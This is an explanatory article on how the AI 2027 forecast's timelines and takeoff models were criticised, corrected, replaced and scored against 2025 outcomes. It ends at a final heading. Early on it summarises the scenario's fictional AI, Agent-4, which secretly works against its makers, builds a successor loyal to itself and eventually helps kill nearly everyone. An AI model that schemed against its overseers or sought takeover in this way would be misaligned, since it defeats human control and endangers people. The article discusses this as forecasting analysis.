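# How AI 2027 was criticised, revised and scored, and Scott Alexander's part in it

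## What AI 2027 forecast in April 2025, and what its authors believed

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI in 2024, published it online on 3 April 2025. The listed authors are Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The story's central idea is that AI companies will soon use AI to do AI research, which could speed up progress enough to take AI from expert programming to superintelligence (far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) in about a year.

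The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. During 2025 and 2026 its AI agents grow from clumsy assistants into useful programmers, and by early 2026 they speed up its research on algorithms by 50%. In February 2027 China steals the company's best model. In March a new model, Agent-3, automates coding, and by September its successor, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and is secretly working against its makers. Safety staff gather evidence of this, someone leaks their memo to the press, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, AIs come to run the economy, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the company holds back for a few months and moves to a safer design, and its AIs turn out to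 be on humanity's side. The authors wrote the race ending first, since it seemed most plausible to them, and added the slowdown ending to show how humans might keep control from the same starting point.

Much of the story is specific enough to check. In notes to the PDF edition, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025 and 80% by early 2026, and that AI companies' revenues would triple over 2025. They considered the story up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, since it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They thought events from 2027 on, when the effects of AI on AI research dominate, could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

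### The title year and the authors' own dates

Most of the authors did not expect all this in 2027, despite the title, and the reason is the difference between a forecast's mode and its median. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. This forecaster thinks it 70% likely that 2027 will end without the milestone. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because delays can be very long and nothing can arrive earlier than now.

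Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) was 2027 while he and his colleagues were drafting. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, mainly, he said, because of a supporting model that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were building for the project. Lifland's median was 2031. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group wrote after newspapers had confused its modes with its medians.

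In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the scenario kept its 2027 date because the schedule had matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, everyone on the team still saw 2027 as at or close to the most likely year, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Those are fair enough reasons for a scenario, but keeping the date was a poor way of telling the public what the team believed, particularly as the published text made the point about medians only in a footnote.

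Alexander was more open about this when he announced the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, though Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year. Other team members, including Alexander, had medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s" and expected automation to go more slowly. He suggested reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning perhaps a one in five chance that things would move at least that quickly. He did not give a specific year of his own.

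Alexander publicly advocated the scenario but did not build the models behind it. He had been a part-time volunteer since October 2024, doing some writing and publicity, and wrote that he could not take credit for the forecast, or even for most of the writing and publicity. On a podcast with Kokotajlo, he compared himself to the Hollywood actor who sits beside the famine expert so that people will listen. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean with writing the content, and Alexander with rewriting it "in an engaging style". Lifland told AXRP that Alexander had spent much less time on the project than the others but was probably a very large contributor to its success. Alexander kept writing for the project after the launch. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA*, he listed several posts on the project's blog that he had written or co-written,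 including its first long reply to critics.

### The two models behind the dates

Several research supplements accompanied the story, including forecasts of computing power, security and the goals AIs might have. Two of them concern the dates. The timelines model estimated when AI would automate coding, and the takeoff model estimated the time from then to superintelligence, which the authors call takeoff. According to Lifland, the plot did not come from either model. The takeoff work influenced the spacing of the milestones, but the two supplements mostly set out the authors' reasoning after the story had taken shape.

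The timelines model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Under the full definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers using 5% of its computing budget, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

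The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The evaluation group METR had found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months over 2019–2025, and faster from 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder needs was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years; Jurkovic's was six weeks.

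They also had to decide whether the doublings would keep an even pace. In a rough calculation with 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they take six years and end in 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which is how the model represents superexponential growth, they take about three years and end in 2028. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a steady pace, 45% to a speed-up and 10% to a slowdown. He thought the doublings might speed up because METR's data showed a recent speed-up, though based on few points, and because someone who can do a one-month project can nearly do a two-month one.

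The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", had more influence on the authors' views. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR had also timed human experts. A curve fitted to past scores reached the level of the best humans during 2026. The forecasters then listed what an AI with such a score would still lack and estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland's median figures were:

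- 18 months for handling longer tasks
- 3 for large codebases
- 6 for working without ready-made feedback
- 1.4 for running parallel projects
- 1.7 for specialised company work
- 6.9 for cost and speed
- 5.5 for anything overlooked

That comes to about three and a half years, which the model shortens because AI would by then be speeding up the research. A bug found later exaggerated this effect. Data supported the figures for task length and for cost and speed, but the others were much closer to informed guesses.

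The time-horizon method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027 for the superhuman coder. The benchmarks-and-gaps method gave Lifland 2028, Jurkovic 2027, and a group of professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch 2032. All of them then adjusted for factors outside the models, such as wars, recessions and the chance that the models were wrong. Lifland ended at 2030, Jurkovic at 2028 and the FutureSearch group at 2033. Lifland only partly trusted his own models, and his final date was two to three years later than the dates they gave.

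*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) begins with the superhuman coder, the milestone at which the timelines model ends. It assumes this milestone is reached in March 2027 and estimates the path through three more. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing what to investigate, again 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers. Roughly, a company that had one would get more from automated researchers alone than from its best people working without AI. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than that, and artificial superintelligence extends the superiority to every cognitive task.

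For each step, they first asked how long humans would need with no AI help and no growth in the computing power used for training. Then they divided that time by uplift, meaning how many times faster research on AI algorithms and other software goes with AI help than without it. They guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, since experiments would still take time and someone would have to decide which ones to run. Uplift in overall AI progress is lower still, because about half of that progress comes from adding computing power. In the story, a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic research in June 2027 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

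| Milestone | Date in the story | Model's median date | Uplift in AI research | Human-only time to next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5× | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25× | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250× | 95 years |
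| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000× | – |

Between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, for instance, uplift rises from 5 to 25. At an intermediate value of 11, work that would take humans four years takes a little over four months, close to the 0.3 years that the full simulation gives. The later steps are shortened far more and are far less certain. Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

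Alexander made the informal case for this part in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that smarter researchers use the same computing power more efficiently, and that about half of the gains since 2020 had come from better algorithms. This was his answer to sceptics who expect a shortage of computing power to hold AI progress back.

### Reception and the invitation to critics

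The scenario reached many more people than forecasting documents usually do. Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the site and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Axios' *First look* (2026) later reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it. Lifland thought it spread because it was a story, which feels more real than an abstract argument and which people finish. Kokotajlo's record must have helped too. In his 2021 forecast *What 2026 Looks Like*, he had anticipated developments including large export controls on AI chips and models that reason step by step in text.

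One of the fullest favourable responses was *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which Max Harms wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. He called the scenario really impressive and broadly shared its outlook. His own most likely date for humanity losing control was in 2028. He doubted that one company would lead so clearly, or that coding would be "fully automated" by March 2027. His best point was that a story built by asking at each step what is most likely to happen next leaves out wars, crashes and scandals, because each is unlikely, and that most such shocks slow things down. He therefore expected the scenario to look too fast in hindsight, and wished the authors had given that warning more prominently. The AI 2027 team accepted this point in a reply to another writer, using the example of a market crash, a war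 over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66%.

Steve Newman was more sceptical. In *When Decades Become Days*, on his blog Second Thoughts, he credited the team with the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise. But he thought the takeoff forecast amounted to a bet against Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole job. If 5% of the work stays at its old pace, the job can never go more than 20 times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Newman expected at least one such bottleneck, and even one would rule out doing a century of research in about a year.

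The project endorsed the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's answer that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at every part of the research, so no slow human tasks remain to hold it up. Greenblatt granted that the objection has some force at the earlier, superhuman coder stage, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments could matter a great deal. But he thought better judgement about which experiments to run might make the same computing power more than 100 times as useful. The high uplift figures in the table depend on this, and nobody had evidence from beyond the human range to settle it.

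AI Futures Project had asked for this kind of argument. It promised $100 to anyone who found an error in the work, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered to bet. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the project's $100 that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate, as of April 2028, than *What 2026 Looks Like*.

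## The 2025 criticism of the models, and the replies

The most detailed criticism of the scenario's dates was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published on 19 June 2025 by titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym. He worked through the timelines model and its code and called the model "pretty bad". His main complaint was that the model's structure had little support from theory or data, while its graphs and simulations made it look rigorous. Alexander had encouraged readers to see the model as rigorous, writing on Astral Codex Ten in April that the research supplements turned the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution".

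Lifland, who had checked a draft of the critique for factual errors, replied within hours for himself and Kokotajlo, but not necessarily for the other authors. Late in 2025, the AI Futures Project published a much longer answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Lifland wrote its main technical argument. Both replies admitted several mistakes but rejected the critique's overall verdict.

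### A time horizon that becomes infinite

Much of the dispute was about superexponential growth in time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic modelled it with a curve that titotal found to have an odd property.

Let T be the time the next doubling takes, and let each later doubling take a fraction d less than the one before. The doublings then take T, T(1 − d), T(1 − d)² and so on. These times shrink fast enough that even an endless series of them has a finite total:

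T + T(1 − d) + T(1 − d)² + … = T/d

The model's median for T was 4.5 months, and d was 10%, so all remaining doublings fit into 45 months and the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The formula does not include the starting horizon. On this curve, going from 15 minutes to the ten years that Lifland thought a superhuman coder needs takes about 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, takes about 45 months. With steady doublings, starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would add more than 13 years. When a Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, according to titotal, although the median moved to 2035.

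The 45-month figure applies only to the median settings. The simulation drew T from a distribution with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts infinity 25 to 90 months away. AI help with research then brings it closer.

Lifland replied that it is a mistake to change only the starting horizon. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, a much weaker AI should also start with much slower doublings. Under this rule, with the curve extended backwards, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This reasoning seems right, but it does not explain why AIs with a 15-minute horizon should already be on such a curve.

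The original reasons for expecting each doubling to take less time than the last were weak. The recent speed-up in METR's data could equally have been a one-off jump or a move to a faster steady pace. titotal also doubted that doublings get easier at longer horizons for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. Another reason, given in a footnote to the forecast, was that companies now released models sooner after finishing them. titotal showed that this would mean real progress was slower than the graph suggests, because the older models had been held back for longer and so were ready earlier than they appear on it. Lifland agreed and withdrew the argument.

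By the time of the full reply he was relying on a different argument, and thought 45% had been too low. Task length means human working time, so an AI that is far better than people at tasks of every length should succeed at every length, which gives it an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute (the computing power needed to match its performance using the training methods of a fixed reference year), growth must become superexponential at some point, because steady doublings would never reach an infinite horizon with finite compute.

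The first of two problems with using this in a forecast is that an AI can be better than people without reaching an 80% success rate. It might complete 90% of year-long tasks and 70% of century-long ones, where people manage 40% and 10%. It would beat them at both lengths, but its 80% horizon would still be finite. Lifland and Jurkovic had made much the same point in a footnote to the April model. In the full reply, Lifland still considered a finite horizon a real possibility, but thought it more likely that a superintelligence's success rate would stay above 80% however long the task.

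The second problem matters more for the dates. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, growth could stay steady until shortly before that. Lifland thought such a late, sharp change was unlikely, because skills such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes apply to long tasks of many kinds. But his intuition was that a substantial speed-up would begin at horizons of weeks to months, and he concluded that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons. The argument gives some reason to expect superexponential growth eventually, but much less reason to start it at 15 minutes, as the April model did in nearly half of its runs.

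### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the model in reverse and found that it reproduced the past badly. With Jurkovic's median settings, the superexponential curve missed METR's past measurements by a wide margin, and the supposedly exponential one fitted only loosely. The model also implied that help from AI made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up research on algorithms by 3–30%.

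The cause was a bug. The model starts with an uplift of 1.1, meaning that AI makes this research 10% faster, and with Lifland's median settings the uplift reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland had meant only the part above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code grew the whole figure, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway along, this gave an uplift of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. For earlier dates, the code's figure fell below 1, which would imply that AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

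Fixing this moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. The fix also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential one worse. The AI Futures Project attributed the better fit to luck, since nobody had run the test before publication. It also warned against relying too much on such tests, because METR's trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks. This caution is reasonable for the fit to past time horizons, but the comparison with Jurkovic's own estimate needed no such data and would have revealed the error.

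### Guesses, code and competing curves

In the authors' preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", the RE-Bench curve was S-shaped, so it levelled off at a ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, it came out at about 0.5, close to the scores AIs already had and far below the 1.5 that the authors took as the level of the best humans. Lifland fairly replied that 0.5 could not be right, because known solutions already scored 1.0. But because the ceiling was assumed, the data gave little support for the predicted date.

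In any case, the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand, not the curve. The curve's 80% range ran from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. At first titotal accused the forecasters of leaving these estimates out of the write-up, then apologised on learning that a table listed them. He still thought most readers would assume that the curve fed into the result. Lifland replied that adjusting a fitted curve by judgement is good practice, and added a sentence to make the adjustment clear. He also conceded that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model, where it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's work on time horizons.

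The runs labelled "exponential" were another mismatch, because the time horizon in them still grew faster than exponentially as AI sped up the research. The authors clarified this too, and accepted that a widely shared time-horizon graph did not come from the model.

The model included no uncertainty for some important numbers. It fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, despite METR's wide error bars, and d at 10%. With the other settings at their medians and no help from AI, reaching a ten-year horizon takes about 51 months if d is 5%, 37 if it is 10% and 28 if it is 15%. Lifland had already added uncertainty about d in an update dated May 2025. This moved the median by only a month, because higher and lower values of d largely cancel out, though they widen the range of plausible dates.

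The most persuasive part of the critique, which does not depend on any bug, is that METR's data fit very different forecasts. METR's trend had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the data almost equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they reached the horizons that Jurkovic (six weeks) and Lifland (ten years) thought a superhuman coder needs.

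| Assumption behind the curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with AI help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster 2024–25 pace continues steadily | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
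| Progress soon levels off | Never | Never |

He endorsed none of these and did not think them equally likely. The AI Futures Project liked the exercise and wrote that it would have suited its own blog. Lifland found the gently accelerating curve less plausible than his own, but that was a judgement about how AI develops, and no one could settle it from the 11 points.

### What the corrections changed

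The largest corrections came from another critic, Peter Johnson, whose suggestions led to Lifland's May update. The most important concerned diminishing returns. In the new version, each doubling of the total research effort put into AI software brings the same amount of progress, so later advances take more effort. This change alone delayed the time-horizon method's median by 13 months. Making superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones delayed it by another five. With some smaller changes, the median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to February 2029, according to Lifland and Jurkovic. The benchmarks-and-gaps median moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

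Also fixing the uplift bug moved the time-horizon median to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move the authors' overall median, then edited his comment to say that it plausibly would. The corrected model's result was close to his own April forecast of 2030. But the delay of more than two years was a serious correction for readers who had taken the model as independent support for 2027.

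### Whether anyone should act on such a model

Titotal objected most to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them", which he had seen happen with *AI 2027*. He wanted a model to have either strong theoretical support or a good record against existing data before anyone relied on it, and he thought this one had neither. He declined to offer a replacement, and advised people to choose plans that would work under very different AI futures and would not backfire badly if they turned out wrong.

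The AI Futures Project agreed with much of that advice, but argued that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. Lifland's example was law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a whole career. Someone who enrols without thinking about AI is in effect betting that it will not upend legal work soon. He thought combining a flawed model with judgement was better than relying on intuition alone. Publishing a model also lets other people find its mistakes, as titotal and Johnson had done.

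In the comments on the critique, one reader cited Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's as a case where a formal model was worse than none. Another, Gregory Lewis, suggested that anyone who wanted to use models should consult many different ones and give *AI 2027*'s very little weight. Lifland pointed out that titotal had not said how likely he thought AGI was by 2030, which matters for deciding which plans are robust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the critique but thought most other AI forecasts would fare worse under the same scrutiny.

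Lifland is right that the law student needs some view of the dates. But when a model's most important numbers come from its authors' intuition, its output is mainly a careful statement of what they believe, and the simulations add little reason to trust it more than their judgement. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### Would an intelligence explosion follow?

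The critique covered the forecast only up to the arrival of a superhuman coder. Other critics doubted that such an AI would lead to superintelligence within about a year, even if it arrived when predicted.

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert criticised the scenario on the grounds that computing power is scarce. He argued that research could accelerate as fast as the scenario describes only if nothing held it back except writing code and using chips efficiently. He also doubted that companies already short of chips would give billions of dollars' worth of them to automated researchers. Whether they would depends on what they got in return, since automated researchers that quickly made AI much cheaper to run would free up more computing power than they used.

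Experiments are an obvious candidate for the bottleneck that Steve Newman expected. Researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and thinking faster does not make a training run finish sooner. Alexander addressed this objection in an April post on Astral Codex Ten, which he said gave his own opinions and not necessarily the team's. He accepted that it had some merit, but argued that the same researchers would still get more done if they thought faster. The team had asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no extra computing power, and most answered "somewhat faster". Alexander expected many such small gains to build on one another until they produced superintelligence in about a year.

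This is a reason to expect some acceleration, but "somewhat faster" is far less than the 25-fold and 250-fold speedups that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in the takeoff forecast. Those figures depend on AIs better than any human researcher, which the people surveyed had never worked with. Most of the evidence on how much AI was speeding up research came in 2026.

Another objection is that AIs can become good at solving real-world problems only by working on them in the world, which is slow. Dwarkesh Patel, who described himself as sceptical going into his interview with Alexander and Kokotajlo (*2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Dwarkesh Podcast), has written that an intelligence explosion would have to be "broadly deployed". The objection seems stronger against the last stage of the scenario than the first. AI research happens largely on computers, so AIs could practise it inside a data centre.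 The scenario's superintelligence is also supposed to master medicine, manufacturing and politics, which offer much less of that kind of practice.

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to have large effects, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, but to spread only as fast as people and organisations can change. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes how their essay and *AI 2027* came to represent opposite visions of the coming years.

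Alexander's April post had already answered part of this. In the scenario, the intelligence explosion happens inside an AI company, which may release few new models during the explosion, so slow adoption elsewhere does not delay it. Factories and regulations matter only afterwards, when a superintelligence tries to transform the economy. His example for that stage was Willow Run, Ford's bomber factory, which was producing one plane an hour three years after the government asked for it. He argued that superintelligences would also have money and government support, because no country would want to fall behind China. They could buy existing car factories and build new ones in special economic zones free of the usual rules.

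The scenario has them do in one year what took Ford three. Alexander admitted he was sceptical of this, though his only grounds were "vague heuristics" and he thought Kokotajlo and the other forecasters had done the research. He doubted that the economy would change so fast, but he defended the one-year path to superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied to Narayanan and Kapoor directly. Programmable Mutter names Alexander as its author, although the reply presents the team's views. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will overcome the limits the two critics describe. If that happens, past rates of adoption are a poor guide to what follows. But the reply refers readers to the timelines and takeoff forecasts for its reasons, so it is only as convincing as those forecasts.

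## Later dates and the first scoring, December 2025 to February 2026

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its two April models with a single one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers both the automation of coding and the takeoff afterwards. The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April timelines model had.

### How the AI Futures Model works

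The first milestone in the new model is an Automated Coder. A company that had one could stop using human programmers, give the AIs 5% of its computing power, and still get as much coding done as the humans would without AI. This is a lower standard than *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder, which also had to be 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

Like the old time-horizon method, the model extrapolates METR's measurements. Each forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model estimates how much effective compute it takes to reach it. Kokotajlo chose three years and Lifland about 125. Those figures are a little over five doublings apart, or about two and a half years at 5.5 months per doubling, which both then took as the current pace. These requirements are largely guesses. Kokotajlo wrote that he was unsure whether one month would be enough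 or 100 years would be needed.

Effective compute grows with better software as well as with more computing power. As it grows, AIs can do a larger share of the coding, so the company can run experiments faster. What it learns makes its software more efficient, which raises effective compute again. This loop is limited partly because experiments need computing power as well as programmers. Also, a hundred times as much coding labour working in parallel counts as only about ten times as much speed, and improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

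Once AI has automated coding, progress depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. If only taste is improving, each doubling of uplift takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, where m is the number of doublings of taste per doubling of software efficiency and β measures how quickly further gains get harder. In Lifland's median settings, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before, and better taste alone does not make progress accelerate. In the April takeoff model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before.

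The settings are uncertain enough that doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations. The new model also includes growth in computing power, which the April takeoff model left out. After adjusting for other factors, Lifland put the chance of superintelligence at 30% within a year of an Automated Coder and 60% within three years.

### Why the model's date moved

With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential, or September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model predicts December 2031. The project split the five-year gap from the earlier date roughly like this:

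| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedups from AI before full automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and workforce | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| New estimates of time-horizon growth and other settings | 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. The old model, as first published, ignored diminishing returns to software research. It also overestimated the uplift from AIs partway to a superhuman coder, and the uplift bug caused about half of that overestimate.

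New evidence had a much smaller effect. About 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old settings predicted, and the authors said that better modelling had changed their views more than new data had. Most of the delay therefore came from problems that were already in the model in April 2025. The five years are also counted from the model as first published. After the corrections that Peter Johnson and titotal prompted, its time-horizon median was already November 2029, only about two years before the new date.

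### What the authors believed

The authors' beliefs changed less than the model did. The table uses Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the project's more precise term for what it had called AGI.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's model, superhuman coder | January 2027 | December 2031 |
| Lifland's median, coding automation | 2030 | Early 2032 |
| Lifland's median, TED-AI | 2031 | January 2035 |
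| Kokotajlo's median, coding automation | 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median, TED-AI | 2028 | December 2030 |

The coding rows understate the change, because the January dates are for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than the superhuman coder used in April. The two are roughly a year apart in Lifland's model, so his forecast for the same milestone probably moved by closer to three years than two. None of these dates are Alexander's.

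Lifland had been right to make his April forecast later than his model's. In December he again chose a later date, forecasting the Automated Coder for mid-2032 where the model gave late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives his median before that update as early 2032.

Kokotajlo's intuition was that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of only a year or two, but he thought this was probably wrong and kept the model's median. He also tried the model with exponential growth in time horizons, which moved his Automated Coder date to 2034, or to 2030 with the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data.

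Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found the model even more sensitive than that. It has 33 adjustable numbers, and he reported that changing the one that controls how superexponential the growth is could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he tried a version with eight numbers and no time horizons. It left out superexponential growth and never let AI fully automate the research, but its median date for 99% automation of AI research and development was still 2032. This somewhat supports the authors' dates, but Kwa called his inputs "basically educated guesses" and took them partly from other timelines models, so his result is not very independent of theirs.

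### How the press reported it

Newspapers treated the new model as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a republished Guardian story, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now forecast superintelligence for 2034. TechCentral.ie also gave 2034 and reported that the authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s.

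The AI Futures Project published its clarification on 27 January. The project objected that some articles implied the authors had been confident about 2027, and that several compared the authors' old mode with a new median. Articles had also presented the default forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings.

These objections are fair. Inc.'s readers would have thought Kokotajlo had moved his forecast by seven years, when his median for TED-AI had moved by between two and three. But the articles were right that his forecast was now later, and the authors had made the mistake easy by not reporting their old medians or new modes very prominently, as they admitted. Even a sympathetic commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the forecast had moved from 2027 to 2031, and wrote that such a drastic slowdown had cost the team some trust. The project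 changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

### Scoring the predictions for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published on 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast, and averaged the multipliers by category. Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, with results from 58% to 66% depending on whether they used means or medians.

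| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon, against a central model trajectory | 1× pace | 1.04× pace |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | 1× pace | 0.66× pace |
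| Uplift in AI software research | 1× pace | 0.17× pace |

Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category averages because seven of the 15 concern computing power, and they were much less sure what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than how much there would be. Their reason is sensible, and the result is less flattering to them, but their method gives categories with only one or two predictions, including some that rest on guesswork, as much weight as the seven on computing power. Those seven were mostly on pace, although the authors' best guess was that no company had done a training run larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

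The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was the clearest miss. The best score was 72% when the forecast began, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The score had risen only 2.5 points by then and was still below 85% at the end of the year.

The two figures for time horizons come from a mistake in the graph that accompanied *AI 2027*. The authors meant it to show time horizons in a world that gets a superhuman coder in March 2027, but they drew the curve wrongly, and it rose faster than a typical run of their model with that ending. Time horizons were on schedule when measured against such a run, which is a fair test of the model. But the graph was the prediction that the public saw, and progress was a third slower than it showed. With the new model, the figure would have fallen between the two.

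In the scenario, takeoff fills 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo also calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 50 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. That start is earlier than either man's median for full coding automation, though the two-year takeoff is longer than the roughly one year Kokotajlo expected.

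### How much was AI speeding up research?

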